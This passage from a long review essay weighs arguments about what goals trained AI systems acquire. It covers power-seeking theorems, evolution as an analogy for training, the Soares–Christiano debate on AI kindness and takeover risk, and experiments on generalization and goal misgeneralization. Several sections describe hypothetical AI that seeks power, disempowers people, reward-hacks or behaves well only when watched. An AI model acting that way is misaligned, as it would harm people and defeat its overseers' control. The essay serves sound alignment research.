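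In the simplest case, one situation offers every lottery available in another, plus some extra ones. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the situation that offers more. If the larger set surrounds the smaller one on every side, the agent is certain to choose it, because whatever its best option in the smaller set, the larger set lets it shift a little more probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Such an agent would also accept a risk of a bad outcome to reach the more powerful position, provided the risk was small enough. This partly supports the inference from a means being useful to an agent pursuing it, although how large a risk the agent would accept depends on its goal.

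With some idealisation, survival fits this pattern, because an agent that stays alive can do nothing and get the same lottery that it would have got by dying. Free information fits it too, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Tarsney therefore recovers some of the convergence that Gallow did not find, by considering agents that care about final outcomes and leaving aside those with strong feelings about their own actions, such as an aversion to seeking power.

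In most real decisions, each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power that covers every pair of situations can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In another, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

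An agent that is easy to please might value three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. It can expect a value of 1 if it rules out the bad outcome, but only 5/6 if it raises the probability of a good one. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It can expect only 1/3 from ruling out an outcome, but 1/2 from raising the probability of the one it wants. Neither ability is more valuable in general, so a forecaster would need to know which kind of agent is more common, and a forecaster who knows nothing about the agents' goals doesn't know that.

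Tarsney's results are most useful for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no expected-utility maximiser would rank any other situation above it. Near-absolute power would tempt most such agents unless their prospects were already very good or they would have to give up a great deal to get it. In a world where many agents compete and even the strongest can't hope to control everything, convergence might be of little use for predicting what they will do.

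Someone who expects a single AI system to become far more capable than everyone else therefore has more reason to rely on these theorems than someone who expects many systems of similar ability. Tarsney notes that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be more than enough to worry about. But he gives no general figure for how much likelier agents with random goals are to choose more power than less, and he doesn't argue that the goals of real systems will be close to random.

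He also points out that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If some friends are ordering a pizza and will all agree to whatever toppings any one of them suggests, each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. Agents have a reason to take power from one another when they want different things and won't give way. To prove that an agent would gain by disempowering people, a theorem would need a model that includes those people, what they want and how they would respond, and none of these models does.

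## Evolution and human nature as evidence about other minds

The theorems about random goals leave out how a mind comes to have its goals. Biologists and psychologists have studied how animals and people got theirs, so many writers on AI look to animals and people for evidence. Some treat evolution as an example of a selection process and ask whether the creatures it produced wanted what it selected for. Others treat the species on Earth as a sample of minds and look for traits that evolved repeatedly. Still others look mainly at humans, because researchers know far more about how values develop in humans than in any other animal.

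These uses are easy to confuse. For example, people's use of contraception is evidence about what selection can produce, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how often intelligent species evolve or whether they tend to be sociable.

### The contraception argument

Natural selection preserves genes that leave more copies of themselves. Biologists measure an organism's success by its inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of its genes that it passes on by having offspring and helping relatives. Fitness is the closest thing evolution has to a target, yet hardly anyone tries to maximise it. People want sex, food, company and status, which tended to lead to descendants in our ancestors' environment. When reliable contraception became available, many people used it to have sex without having children.

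*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) used human evolution as an example of how a process searching for systems that score well on some criterion may find a system with its own goals, which can differ from the criterion. Yudkowsky later drew a stronger lesson, writing that training hard on an exact target doesn't create a mind that keeps pursuing that target in new surroundings, and that this is what happened in "the only case we know about" (quoted in Pope's *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, 2022). He and Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, repeated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

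Human evolution shows that selecting for one thing can produce creatures that want another, but a single case can't show how often this happens. Human evolution supports a prediction about AI only if it resembles AI training in whatever respects caused the mismatch.

### Genes and learning

Quintin Pope argues that evolution shaped human values only indirectly. It acted on genes, which influence how a brain learns and which experiences it finds rewarding, and each person's values then developed through years of learning. Someone who knew everything about a person's learning process, reward circuitry and surroundings would learn nothing more about that person's values from the history of natural selection. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the parameters that produce a network's thinking, so Pope thinks AI training is more like learning within a human lifetime than like evolution.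 He adds that a genome has very few parameters compared with a brain or a modern network, and that the number of parameters greatly affects how a system learns.

Pope gave rough weights to the evidence about how a trained system's values relate to its training. He gave human learning about 60 per cent, evolution 4 per cent, and everything else, including economics, microbial ecology and machine learning results, 36 per cent. He said he had not considered these weights very deeply, and later added that he had shifted a good deal of weight to machine learning results.

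He also argues that evolution could not have made people value their genetic fitness. No ancestral human had the concept, so none could have cared about it slightly more than others, and selection can't act on a trait that doesn't vary. Hubinger and colleagues had made a similar point. Nothing that early humans saw or felt showed them that DNA existed, so a brain that aimed at fitness would have needed an inborn model of it. It is much easier to have goals about food and pain, which people experience directly. The idea of human welfare appears constantly in a language model's training data, whereas ancestral humans never encountered the idea of fitness.

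This removes one possible cause of the mismatch, but having the concept is not enough. Many people now understand genetic fitness well, and almost none have adopted it as their aim. Men don't compete fiercely to donate to sperm banks, for example. Pope could reply that nothing rewards people for pursuing fitness, whereas developers can reward a network for doing what people want. That difference is real, but experiments are needed to find out how closely the network's goal would then match what the developers intended.

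In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) disputed the common claim that evolution trained humans in the ancestral environment and then deployed them in the modern one. Every child starts learning afresh, so a hunter-gatherer and a modern city-dweller are more like two networks of the same design trained on different data. Differences between them therefore don't show what a system that has finished training does in new circumstances.

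This is true of people who grew up with modern contraception, but not everyone who uses it did. The contraceptive pill came on the market in the United States in 1960, and many of the first women to take it had grown up without it. As adults, they chose a new option that their existing desires made attractive, which is closer to what people fear from AI. The match is still imperfect, because adults go on learning, while developers usually fix a network's parameters before releasing it.

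Yudkowsky has made the same argument about ice cream, which people love although it did not exist when their taste for sugar and fat evolved. According to a reader's summary of *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope answers that evolution couldn't select against a liking for something nobody had eaten, whereas developers can punish a network for misbehaving. Punishment works for misbehaviour that developers can see, but it doesn't help with options that first appear after training or with a system that behaves well until training ends.

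### The jump in human ability

Some people also use evolution to predict a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly improve across many fields and the methods that kept it safe stop working. Humans seem to have undergone something similar, since their technology advanced greatly within a tiny fraction of evolutionary time.

Pope explains the human case by an odd feature of evolution. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes over a billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while evolution adjusts the species' genes once. Most animals lose nearly everything they learned when they die, but culture let humans pass some of it on. Pope estimates that even if only a ten-thousandth of each generation's learning survived this way, culture would still have advanced about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

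He argues that developers could reproduce that situation only by creating an inner learner whose objective did not include human values, giving it billions of times more optimisation than the process that built it, and then letting it run unsupervised. He compares people who expect AI to repeat the human jump with engineers who expect their cars to explode because another firm's did, even though that firm had fitted its cars with landmines in place of hubcaps.

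Pope concludes that once we understand the mechanism behind the human jump and see that AI development lacks it, we shouldn't refer to evolution at all when forecasting AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments that take a base rate from a group of cases (a reference class), because the mechanism hardly ever carries over exactly.

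Pope's rule is sensible when we know the whole mechanism. If landmines caused every explosion, the clowns' cars are no evidence about petrol tanks. His account of the jump in human ability comes fairly close to that standard. The gap between human desires and genetic fitness is harder to explain fully. It may come from the two levels of optimisation, the missing concept, the change of surroundings or something more general about selection, and only some of these are absent from AI training.

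*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that evolution did align humans with reproduction, so there is no failure to explain. By evolution's own measure, human intelligence has been an enormous success, because there are now billions of people. The essay adds that if intelligent creatures commonly drifted away from reproduction, we should find the remains of earlier civilisations, perhaps of dinosaurs or elephants, that stopped reproducing as they became more intelligent and died out.

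The size of the human population is reasonable evidence against the claim that the mismatch ruined evolution's results. The absence of ruins from earlier species is weaker evidence, because it may show only that none of them reached the stage at which the mismatch could do such damage. Reliable contraception is also very recent, and in more than half of all countries women now have too few children on average to replace the population. As in CoinRun, a system with a mistaken goal can do well as long as that goal leads to the same actions as the intended one.

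Pope doesn't claim that human learning reproduces its own target either. He imagines a button that would stimulate a person's reward circuitry as strongly as possible but kill someone they love. Most people would refuse to press it, so in that sense they are misaligned with the rewards that trained them. But he thinks their values still have a lot in common with what they found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs doesn't want a future without dogs, and he doubts that giving such a person great power would change this.

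On either comparison, a trained system probably won't want its training target as an end in itself. The disagreement is about how far its goals will be from what the training rewarded. The two comparisons overlap even here, because wanting sex and loving one's children are both related to reproduction.

### Traits that evolved more than once

Biologists can't rerun evolution on a whole planet, but they can look for convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at the same trait. Humans and octopuses both have eyes with a lens that forms an image on a retina, although their last common ancestor had no such eye. Because this kind of eye evolved at least twice on Earth, it seems more likely to evolve on other planets too.

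In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to the animals of the Burgess Shale, which lived about 500 million years ago, and letting it play again. He thought luck had largely decided which of those lineages survived, so a replay would almost certainly not lead to humans. Simon Conway Morris, who had studied the same fossils, disagreed. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he collected many examples of convergence and argued that most problems living things face have only a few good solutions. He therefore thought that something like human intelligence was close to inevitable once complex life had begun on a planet like Earth.

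In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), the philosopher Russell Powell argued that convergence between distant lineages is better evidence than convergence between close relatives. Close relatives may evolve the same trait because they inherited the same developmental machinery, so their similarity is weak evidence about life that lacks it. Powell defended part of Gould's view, especially about animal body plans, but he thought evolution was more likely to produce minds again than those body plans. Vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and squid, seem to have evolved complex brains separately.

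Cephalopods are the most striking case. Their lineage separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, and the common ancestor probably had a very simple nervous system. An octopus has around 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms, and can learn to open jars. Birds separated from mammals over 300 million years ago. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs, and some jays that have stolen other birds' food will move their own if another bird saw them hide it.

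Crows and octopuses are reasonable evidence that intelligence can evolve outside the primates. They are weaker evidence about what intelligent creatures care about. Crows form long partnerships and look after their young for weeks, while most octopuses live alone, never raise their young after hatching and sometimes eat one another. Intelligence evidently doesn't guarantee sociability, even among animals, and how a species finds food and breeds may matter more.

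Counting species also overstates how much evidence there is. All animals with nervous systems inherited similar nerve cells and chemical signals, and birds and mammals also inherited some of the same brain structures. Even human and octopus eyes, a textbook case of convergent evolution, develop using some of the same genes.

Statisticians can calculate the effect of such similarity. If we want to estimate how common a trait is, and the correlation between any two species is r, then n species provide only as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. If r is 0.5, a hundred species provide about as much information as two independent ones, and so do a million. The true correlations are unknown and differ from pair to pair, but the calculation shows why we would learn much less about possible minds from another thousand species of beetle than from one creature with a separate origin.

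All known life probably has a single origin. Our own case also involves a selection effect, because anyone who wonders whether intelligent life is common must belong to a species that evolved intelligence, however common or rare such species are. Our existence is therefore poor evidence for Conway Morris's conclusion.

Shared selection pressures make some comparisons between animals and AI misleading. Natural selection explains why nearly every animal avoids injury and looks for food, so these instincts don't confirm instrumental convergence, Bostrom's claim that agents with different goals would all try to survive and gain resources. A gazelle runs from a lion because animals that ran left more descendants, not because it has worked out that staying alive would serve its other goals. An AI system might lack these instincts and still try to survive because survival would serve its goals.

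### Humans as the best-known case

In 2022 Turner and Pope argued that researchers had neglected humans, the best evidence available about how minds acquire values. One of their examples was the puzzle of how to design a mind that values diamonds. Researchers had approached it by considering an idealised agent with enormous computing power, although some people already care about diamonds. Since those people exist, there must be a true explanation of how genes and experience led them to care, but it may be impossible to give the idealised agent the same interest.

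A critic objected that hardly anyone values diamonds for their chemistry, since people mostly want them as a symbol of wealth, as advertisers have taught them to. The objection shows that the evidence from human beings includes mistakes about what they value, and an AI developer could make the same kind of mistake.

Other critics doubted that the causes of human decency would work in a powerful machine. People live among others of roughly equal strength, and they often treat animals badly. Defenders of Turner and Pope's approach replied that parents love children who depend on them completely, and that some people give up meat for animals' sake. They argued that aeroplanes use the same aerodynamics as birds to lift far heavier loads, and that researchers should likewise find out how human decency arises before deciding that it can't work on a larger scale.

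Pope also calculated that choosing the kindest person in a thousand takes only about ten halvings of the group, because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. If so little selection makes a noticeable difference, the causes of kindness may have plenty of room to be strengthened. But choosing the cruellest person takes the same number of halvings. The variation among people shows that human development can lead to very different values, and we would need to know what causes the differences to predict which values a similar process would produce in a machine.

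Yudkowsky drew a more cautious lesson from human nature in a 2008 essay on the psychological unity of humankind. He argued that complicated mental machinery must be nearly universal in a species that reproduces sexually. Suppose a piece of machinery needs six genes, each present in a tenth of the population. If people inherit them independently, only one person in a million will have all six. Each gene is then of little use, so selection can't build the machinery until its parts are common. People therefore share a great deal of mental machinery. They notice their differences but overlook what they share, because nobody they know lacks it, and they come to expect it in every mind.

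This limits what can be learned from billions of people, though it doesn't refute Turner and Pope. Each life is a separate test of how upbringing affects values, but all of these tests use versions of the same brain. Pope accepts that human learning covers a tiny region of mind design space, but replies that the evolutionary comparison is even narrower because the human species evolved only once.

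How much we can learn about AI from humans depends on how similar AI systems are to them. According to the reader's summary of Pope's objections to Yudkowsky, Pope expects AI systems to occupy a small part of mind design space because they learn from human writing and in ways fairly similar to people. Nobody disputes that human writing is important in training, but it is much less certain that gradient descent resembles the way children learn to care about others.

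Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, point out that the norms and institutions that restrain people don't yet restrain AI systems. So even if a very powerful AI had ordinary human motives, absolute rulers may be a better guide to its behaviour than ordinary citizens, who are restrained by neighbours, employers and the police.

### Would an unshaped mind keep a little kindness?

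In 2023 Soares and Paul Christiano argued about whether AI systems might care about people at least slightly. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares defended the claim that an AI with no concern for living things would destroy all life that began on Earth. If he is right, a small amount of concern might make an enormous difference, because a system that controlled the resources of many stars could give humanity a comfortable future using a tiny fraction of them.

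Christiano defined kindness as willingness to spend some resources on helping existing weak creatures get what they want. He thought humanity would spend far more than a millionth of its resources this way. He understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90 per cent confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. That would make the AI at least a million times less kind than humans, the only intelligent species anyone has studied, and Christiano asked what justified such confidence.

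One possible answer is that people chose kindness as the trait to ask about only because they happen to have it. Christiano replied that any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would kill them. That question doesn't depend on human tastes, unlike the question of whether aliens enjoy ice cream.

He also argued that kindness on such a small scale is barely a disadvantage, so selection would hardly act against it. It might appear in any mind with a large and untidy collection of preferences. AI systems might also acquire it by learning to imitate people, who are often kind, and because developers reward them for at least appearing kind. He accepted that training could remove kindness if it continued long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious disadvantage.

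Soares replied that there are many ways to care about someone's preferences, and that most of them would not be good for people. An AI might grant every wish, so that only people who wished carefully enough would survive. It might try to satisfy a baby's present preferences and never let the baby grow up. Soares also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He said he might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but would rather spend it on satisfying them in a way that eventually taught the fish the meaning of friendship, which isn't what the fish want.

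Christiano thought this made helping sound much harder than it is. If people tried to help a weaker species and found that it hated their plan, most of them would try something else. They wouldn't need a perfect theory of the species' deepest wishes to see that it didn't want to die. Soares answered that the danger he had in mind was less obvious, because creatures without very consistent preferences might agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start.

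The exchange changed Soares's view a little. He took more seriously the possibility that an AI would keep people alive and alter them to suit itself, and thought the argument might raise its probability to at least one in a thousand. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent. He thought that an AI might care slightly about people and still kill them in a conflict, or because it wanted something else more. A contributor who later opened the discussion *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* wrote that the matter still felt unresolved.

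### What made people kind

Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas about where human kindness came from. Soares, in *Niceness is unnatural*, assumes that kinder ancestors had more children, presumably because others trusted them and formed alliances with them. But he thinks caring about one's partners is only one way to get those benefits. A creature could instead build a reputation for honesty, let others inspect its mind, or merge completely with its allies. Cleaner fish, for example, eat parasites off larger fish and usually don't bite the skin, though they would prefer to eat it, because a fish they bite may swim away or chase them. This cooperation doesn't seem to require any concern for the larger fish. Soares's view would be less plausible if species that evolved social life independently regularly came to care about companions who were of no use to them.

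Soares also suggests that people imagine other minds using the same mental machinery that they use for their own. If so, thinking about another person's pain can easily become painful. An AI with separate machinery for predicting people might understand their pain without feeling anything like it. This explanation would look weaker if people with little capacity to feel others' pain were just as kind as everyone else. The argument about AI would look weaker if networks trained on human behaviour used the same internal structures to represent people and to guide their own choices.

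On Turner and Pope's account, fairly crude rewards and a general learning process lead most children to care about particular people. Genes can't contain a description of a child's actual family, so the child has to learn this attachment. If the account is correct, developers might be able to reproduce the learning without copying the whole history of the species. Evidence that kindness needs a lot of specialised inborn machinery would count against this argument, as would evidence that training with similar rewards reliably produces systems that act kindly only when someone is watching.

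Christiano noted that Yudkowsky's explanation of human kindness involves many contingent facts, including the trading of favours, empathy, religion and the difficulty of keeping track of who is related to whom. Yudkowsky takes this long list as a sign that other minds would be unlikely to follow the same path. Christiano drew the opposite conclusion, because each item seems to be a separate source of kindness, and a different species would probably have some sources of its own.

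The chance that a new kind of mind would be slightly kind depends heavily on whether one cause of kindness is enough or all of them are needed. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten possible causes and that the mind has a 30 per cent chance of having each one, independently of the others. If any single cause is enough, there is about a 97 per cent chance that the mind will be slightly kind. If all ten are needed, the chance is about six in a million. Neither Christiano nor Soares can show from the human case alone which assumption is closer to the truth, because people have all the human causes together, and their kindness is compatible with both.

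Soares also argues that an AI might lose its kindness by reflecting on its goals. It might notice that it cares only about people it can see and resolve the inconsistency by ceasing to care about anyone. But in one of his examples, reflection makes someone kinder. A person who enjoys being snide about rival groups, but has a faint doubt about it, eventually reforms after thinking it over. Reflection can turn small differences into large ones, but the example gives no reason to think that it usually eliminates kindness.

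A contributor to the discussion of slightly nice AIs raised a different problem, that human kindness depends heavily on who belongs to the group. They asked how many of your own children would have to be threatened with starvation before you would kill a dog for meat. For most people the number would be small. This doesn't contradict Christiano, who was talking about help that takes almost no resources, but it means his argument gives little reason to expect kindness from an AI if people are ever seriously in its way.

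An AI may also not need to be kind in the way humans are. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* notes that image classifiers make mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use. An AI with strange motives might likewise behave safely. But the essay calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives to stop a system smarter than people from seizing power.

### Does intelligence need many values?

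Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that an intelligent agent with one overriding goal, such as making paperclips, is unrealistic. He begins with living things, which have to keep rebuilding themselves to survive. Animals can't wait for natural selection to correct their mistakes, so they have evolved internal mechanisms that reject bad actions in advance. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. The psychologist Donald Campbell called these mechanisms vicarious selectors. People have many, including hunger, fear, attachment and a sense of fairness. These selectors respond to different things, often conflict and never add up to a single score.

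Heylighen thinks that this untidiness is essential to intelligence because of what AI researchers call the frame problem. An agent can't examine every possible consequence of every action. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has about 4 × 10^88 possible sequences of moves, and a 500-word answer drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary has 10^2000 possibilities. An agent therefore has to ignore nearly everything and concentrate on what is relevant. Heylighen argues that values make some things relevant, so an agent that cared only about a single goal would have nothing to narrow its search.

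His own chess example counts against this last step. A chess program can't examine all those sequences either, but programs have been able to beat the world champion since 1997. They examine promising moves and quickly estimate how good each position is. Such a program has many standards of relevance, which may include the king's safety, the number of pieces and control of the centre, but it uses them only because they help it achieve its one final goal, winning.

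Heylighen calls any such standard a value, and he counts a bat's echolocation among its vicarious selectors. Bostrom would say that most of these standards are means. Once we separate means from ends, the frame problem is a good argument that an intelligent agent needs many ways to decide what to pay attention to, but it doesn't show that the agent must want many things for their own sake.

Heylighen could fairly reply that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, whereas real life keeps producing situations that nobody planned for. Success at chess doesn't prove that a single-minded agent could manage a factory or a war. The animals that cope well with open-ended surroundings all have many drives, but they got them from natural selection, which builds creatures by adding one mechanism to another. These animals therefore can't show whether a mind built in another way would need many drives.

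He also argues that no agent could remove every possible obstacle to making paperclips, because the list would include termites, sunspots, software bugs and every living person. This is true, but an agent can remove some obstacles without a complete list. Even with limited foresight, humans eradicated smallpox and, without trying to, drove the dodo to extinction.

A mind with many values need not be kind to people, because human welfare might not be one of them. Heylighen writes that conflicting values limit one another, so that no single aim leads to extremes. But the emperors and dictators he mentions had all the usual human values and still resorted to wars, coups and poisonings, which he attributes to the competitive instincts of evolved creatures.

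He expects language models in particular to behave well because of how they learn. They produce text by choosing plausible continuations, and he thinks people mostly write things their readers find morally acceptable. He concludes that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest using human flesh. This account is sensible for an ordinary request, but his description of human writing is too optimistic because it leaves out the murderers and conspirators in novels and histories.

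The argument is also strongest for a system that learns only by predicting text. When developers reward a system for completing tasks, they reinforce whatever steps led to success, including steps that no sensible person would have suggested. Heylighen recognises this danger when he discusses reward hacking, in which a system earns reward through a loophole without doing what its designers wanted. He expects that forcing a system to maximise one quantity would make it less creative and less capable. Researchers could test this by training otherwise similar agents, some on one objective and others on several, and comparing how well they handle unfamiliar, open-ended tasks.

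## Experiments on which solutions neural networks learn

Evolution on Earth happened only once, but researchers can train a neural network thousands of times, change one detail and count the results. Many different networks would fit any ordinary set of training data equally well. Experiments can show which of these networks training finds and whether they are the most numerous kind. If they are, counting the networks of each kind is a sensible way to predict what training will produce. Otherwise, a prediction also has to account for whatever else influences training.

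What most networks would do depends on whether we count functions or parameter settings, because many settings can compute the same function. In many networks, each unit adds up its inputs and outputs zero if the total is negative. If a unit always outputs zero, the parameters applied to its output can take any value without changing the function. A function that needs only a few working units therefore corresponds to a much larger range of parameter settings than one that needs them all, and can fill a large part of parameter space even though it is only one of a vast number of functions.

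### Networks that memorise

In 2017 Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier with random labels on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. As Peleg and Hein recount in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), the same architecture (the arrangement of units and connections) reached perfect accuracy on its training data with random labels as well as with correct ones. Random labels contain no pattern, so the network must have memorised them. Networks of this kind do well on new pictures when trained on correct labels, and this can't be merely because they are too small to memorise the training data.

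The badly generalising networks that Belrose and Pope cited came from Tom Goldstein's research group, which changed the training objective to also reward a network for doing badly on a separate set of examples. These "poisoned" networks got nearly every training example right but scored below 53 per cent on test data, where guessing would score 50. A network trained in the ordinary way fitted its training data perfectly and scored 98.5 per cent on the test. When the researchers plotted the ordinary network's position in parameter space after every tenth pass through the data, they found poisoned solutions close to its path.

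Bad solutions therefore exist close to good ones, and something keeps ordinary training from reaching them. Their closeness doesn't show how much of parameter space they fill. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, a 2020 paper from the same group, Huang, Emam and colleagues also compared optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters. They trained one image network with 11 optimisers that use gradients and two that don't, and all 13 trained versions generalised far better than a simple linear model. They concluded that the way error varies across parameter space matters a great deal, whichever optimiser a developer chooses. They also suggested that bad solutions might fill less of that space than good ones.

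### Drawing networks at random

This suggestion became known as the volume hypothesis. The volume of a set of parameter settings is the probability that a random draw lands in it, for example a draw from the distribution that developers use to choose a network's starting parameters. According to the hypothesis, among the settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well have far more volume than those that don't. If so, someone could draw settings at random until one fitted the data, without using gradient descent, and usually get a network that worked on new examples. The more conventional view, which *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) surveys, is that gradient-based training itself tends to find solutions that generalise.

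In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained many copies of the same network, typically between 10,000 and a million, from different random starting points. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the common version that uses a small random batch of examples at each step.) They usually stopped training each copy as soon as it classified all the training examples correctly. They then recorded each copy's answers on a test set and counted how often each complete list of answers came up.

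A test set of a hundred examples with two possible answers each has about 10^30 possible lists of answers. If training were equally likely to produce any of them, a million runs would almost certainly never produce the same list twice, so lists that recur are ones that training favours. Mingard and colleagues argued that gradient descent behaves roughly as if it were picking at random from the parameter settings that fit the data. Peleg and Hein object that this work relies on an approximation for infinitely wide networks, and real networks have finite width.

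Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, actually ran the blind search, which they called guess and check. They drew every parameter at random between −1 and 1, and redrew them all until the network fitted the training data. The network was LeNet, a small image classifier with just over 10,000 parameters, which had to tell two kinds of image apart. They used only 2 to 32 training examples, because blind search quickly becomes impractical as examples are added. Random answers have a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right on all of 16 examples, and about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance on 32.

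The network still had plenty of room to overfit. In slides about the work, Chiang and colleagues report that it could classify every training example correctly while misclassifying 10,000 test examples. Even so, the randomly drawn networks generalised about as well as those that gradient descent found, once the researchers had sorted the networks by loss, a measure of error that also reflects how clearly a network separates the two kinds of image. Without the sorting, gradient descent did much better, because most of the randomly drawn networks had a higher loss. Sorting helps show whether gradient descent has any advantage beyond reaching a low loss, but predicting what training will produce requires the unsorted result.

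Peleg and Hein repeated the test and found another problem, which was that the result depended on the distribution of starting weights. They used each method to obtain 2,000 networks that fitted 16 images of the handwritten digits 0 and 7. With the distribution Chiang and colleagues used, average accuracy on test images was 83.6 per cent for gradient descent and 82.8 per cent for guess and check. With a more usual distribution, gradient descent rose to 96.3 per cent, while guess and check hardly changed.

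The original starting parameters were too large. They made the network's outputs so large that the loss became tiny as soon as the network classified the training images correctly, and training almost stopped. Guess and check doesn't have this problem, because multiplying all the parameters in a layer by the same positive number doesn't change which answer the network gives.

Guessing would score about 50 per cent on this task, so randomly drawn networks achieved about 33 of the 46 points by which properly initialized gradient descent beat guessing. The architecture therefore accounts for most of the improvement, but Peleg and Hein conclude that the networks gradient descent reaches occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the data. In this test, training found a better kind of solution than the most numerous one.

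They also found that making networks wider, with more units in each layer, helped gradient descent but not random drawing. Making them deeper, with more layers, harmed both about equally. They caution that extra depth isn't always harmful.

### When blind search can work

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that the answer can depend on the shape of the network. They studied the simplified problem of reconstructing a table of numbers with a simple underlying pattern from a limited number of measurements. A table of film ratings would have such a pattern if a few basic tastes explained everyone's scores. The network produces its table by combining one block of parameters per layer.

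Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check gets worse as the layers get wider, for units whose response to a negative input mirrors their response to a positive one. Eventually it does no better than drawing a single network without looking at the data. Known results show that gradient descent can succeed on the same problem, so networks provably need it in some cases. For a simpler type of unit, they proved that adding layers improves guess and check and eventually makes it perfect. Gradient descent did well throughout their experiments. Their result on depth conflicts with what Peleg and Hein observed, but it concerns a different kind of network.

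*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) gives conditions under which blind search works for networks whose units switch off when their input is negative. Madhow and Wang assumed that some small network could explain the data, and considered a much larger network whose settings are drawn uniformly from all those that fit the training data. The large network can contain the small one if strongly negative settings keep all the extra units switched off. Most of the remaining parameters can then take any value, so each small solution corresponds to an enormous volume of large ones. Madhow and Wang proved that, given enough training examples, this volume far exceeds the volume of settings that generalise badly.

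Their guarantee depends on the size of the smallest network that explains the data. If the large network becomes ten times wider, its number of parameters grows about a hundredfold, but the limit on its error grows only about tenfold, ignoring logarithmic factors. A similar guarantee holds when some of the training labels are corrupted and the network has to fit those too, although the limit on the error rises with the number of corrupted labels. The guarantee still weakens as the network widens unless the data grow as well, so it doesn't contradict the theorem about width. Madhow and Wang acknowledge that nobody trains networks this way, but they chose the method to isolate what the architecture contributes.

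### The room around a trained network

Researchers can't draw language models at random until one works, so Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, started from a trained network. They moved away from it in many random directions in parameter space and measured how far they could go in each before its predictions changed by more than a small set amount. From these distances they estimated the volume of the region around the network in which networks behave almost identically.

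For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, the estimated probability that a random draw would land in this region was 1 in 10^360,000,000. That is about the chance of picking one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. This probability is relative to all possible draws, including those that can't produce a sentence, so it doesn't show how common the trained model is among settings that would predict text equally well.

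The volume hypothesis is about that second kind of comparison, which Scherlis and Belrose attempted with an image classifier of 3.4 million parameters. They trained one copy normally and poisoned another the way Goldstein's group had. By the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller volume, as the hypothesis predicts. For much of training, however, it had the larger one, apparently because the poisoning slowed its learning. Its volume fell below that of the normal network after about 30,000 steps, around the time it began to overfit.

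These estimates may be far from the true volumes. The regions are extremely long in some directions and thin in others, and a random direction usually misses the long ones. The simplest version of the method therefore gives volumes that are millions of orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this error by sampling the longer, flatter directions more often, but they say it is still unclear how accurate their estimates are. They describe their results as broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis, but they think its strongest form, in which training samples solutions exactly in proportion to their volume and fit, is probably false.

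This evidence counts heavily against giving equal weight to every function that fits the training data, which is the assumption behind the argument that networks must overfit. Counting parameter settings works much better, as Hubinger said it would, because it often correctly predicts that networks will generalise. It is still imperfect, because gradient descent can be biased towards some solutions for reasons other than the number of parameter settings that produce them. Researchers have directly compared predictions from counting with the results of gradient descent only on very small tasks. The evidence from Pythia is also limited, because many current language models have thousands of times as many parameters and developers train them further with reward.

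A large volume also doesn't guarantee that a solution is the one people want. Image classifiers are easy to fool with tiny changes to a picture. In their slides, Chiang and colleagues compare two ways of dividing the same data into classes, one of which has over 10,000 times the volume of the other. They leave for future work the question of whether architectures might favour fragile solutions because they have more volume.

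### From functions to goals

Developers want to know what a network will try to do in a new situation, as well as whether its answers are correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studied this in agents that learned simple video games through reward. One agent kept running to the right-hand end of its CoinRun levels after the coin had moved. It still dodged enemies and obstacles competently. Its reward had always been correct, with 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else.

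The researchers got the same behaviour when they repeated the training from different random starting points. Training was therefore consistently biased towards some of the goals that fitted the levels. If it had selected arbitrarily among them, each run should have produced an agent with a different peculiar aim. Counting the possible goals could not have revealed this bias.

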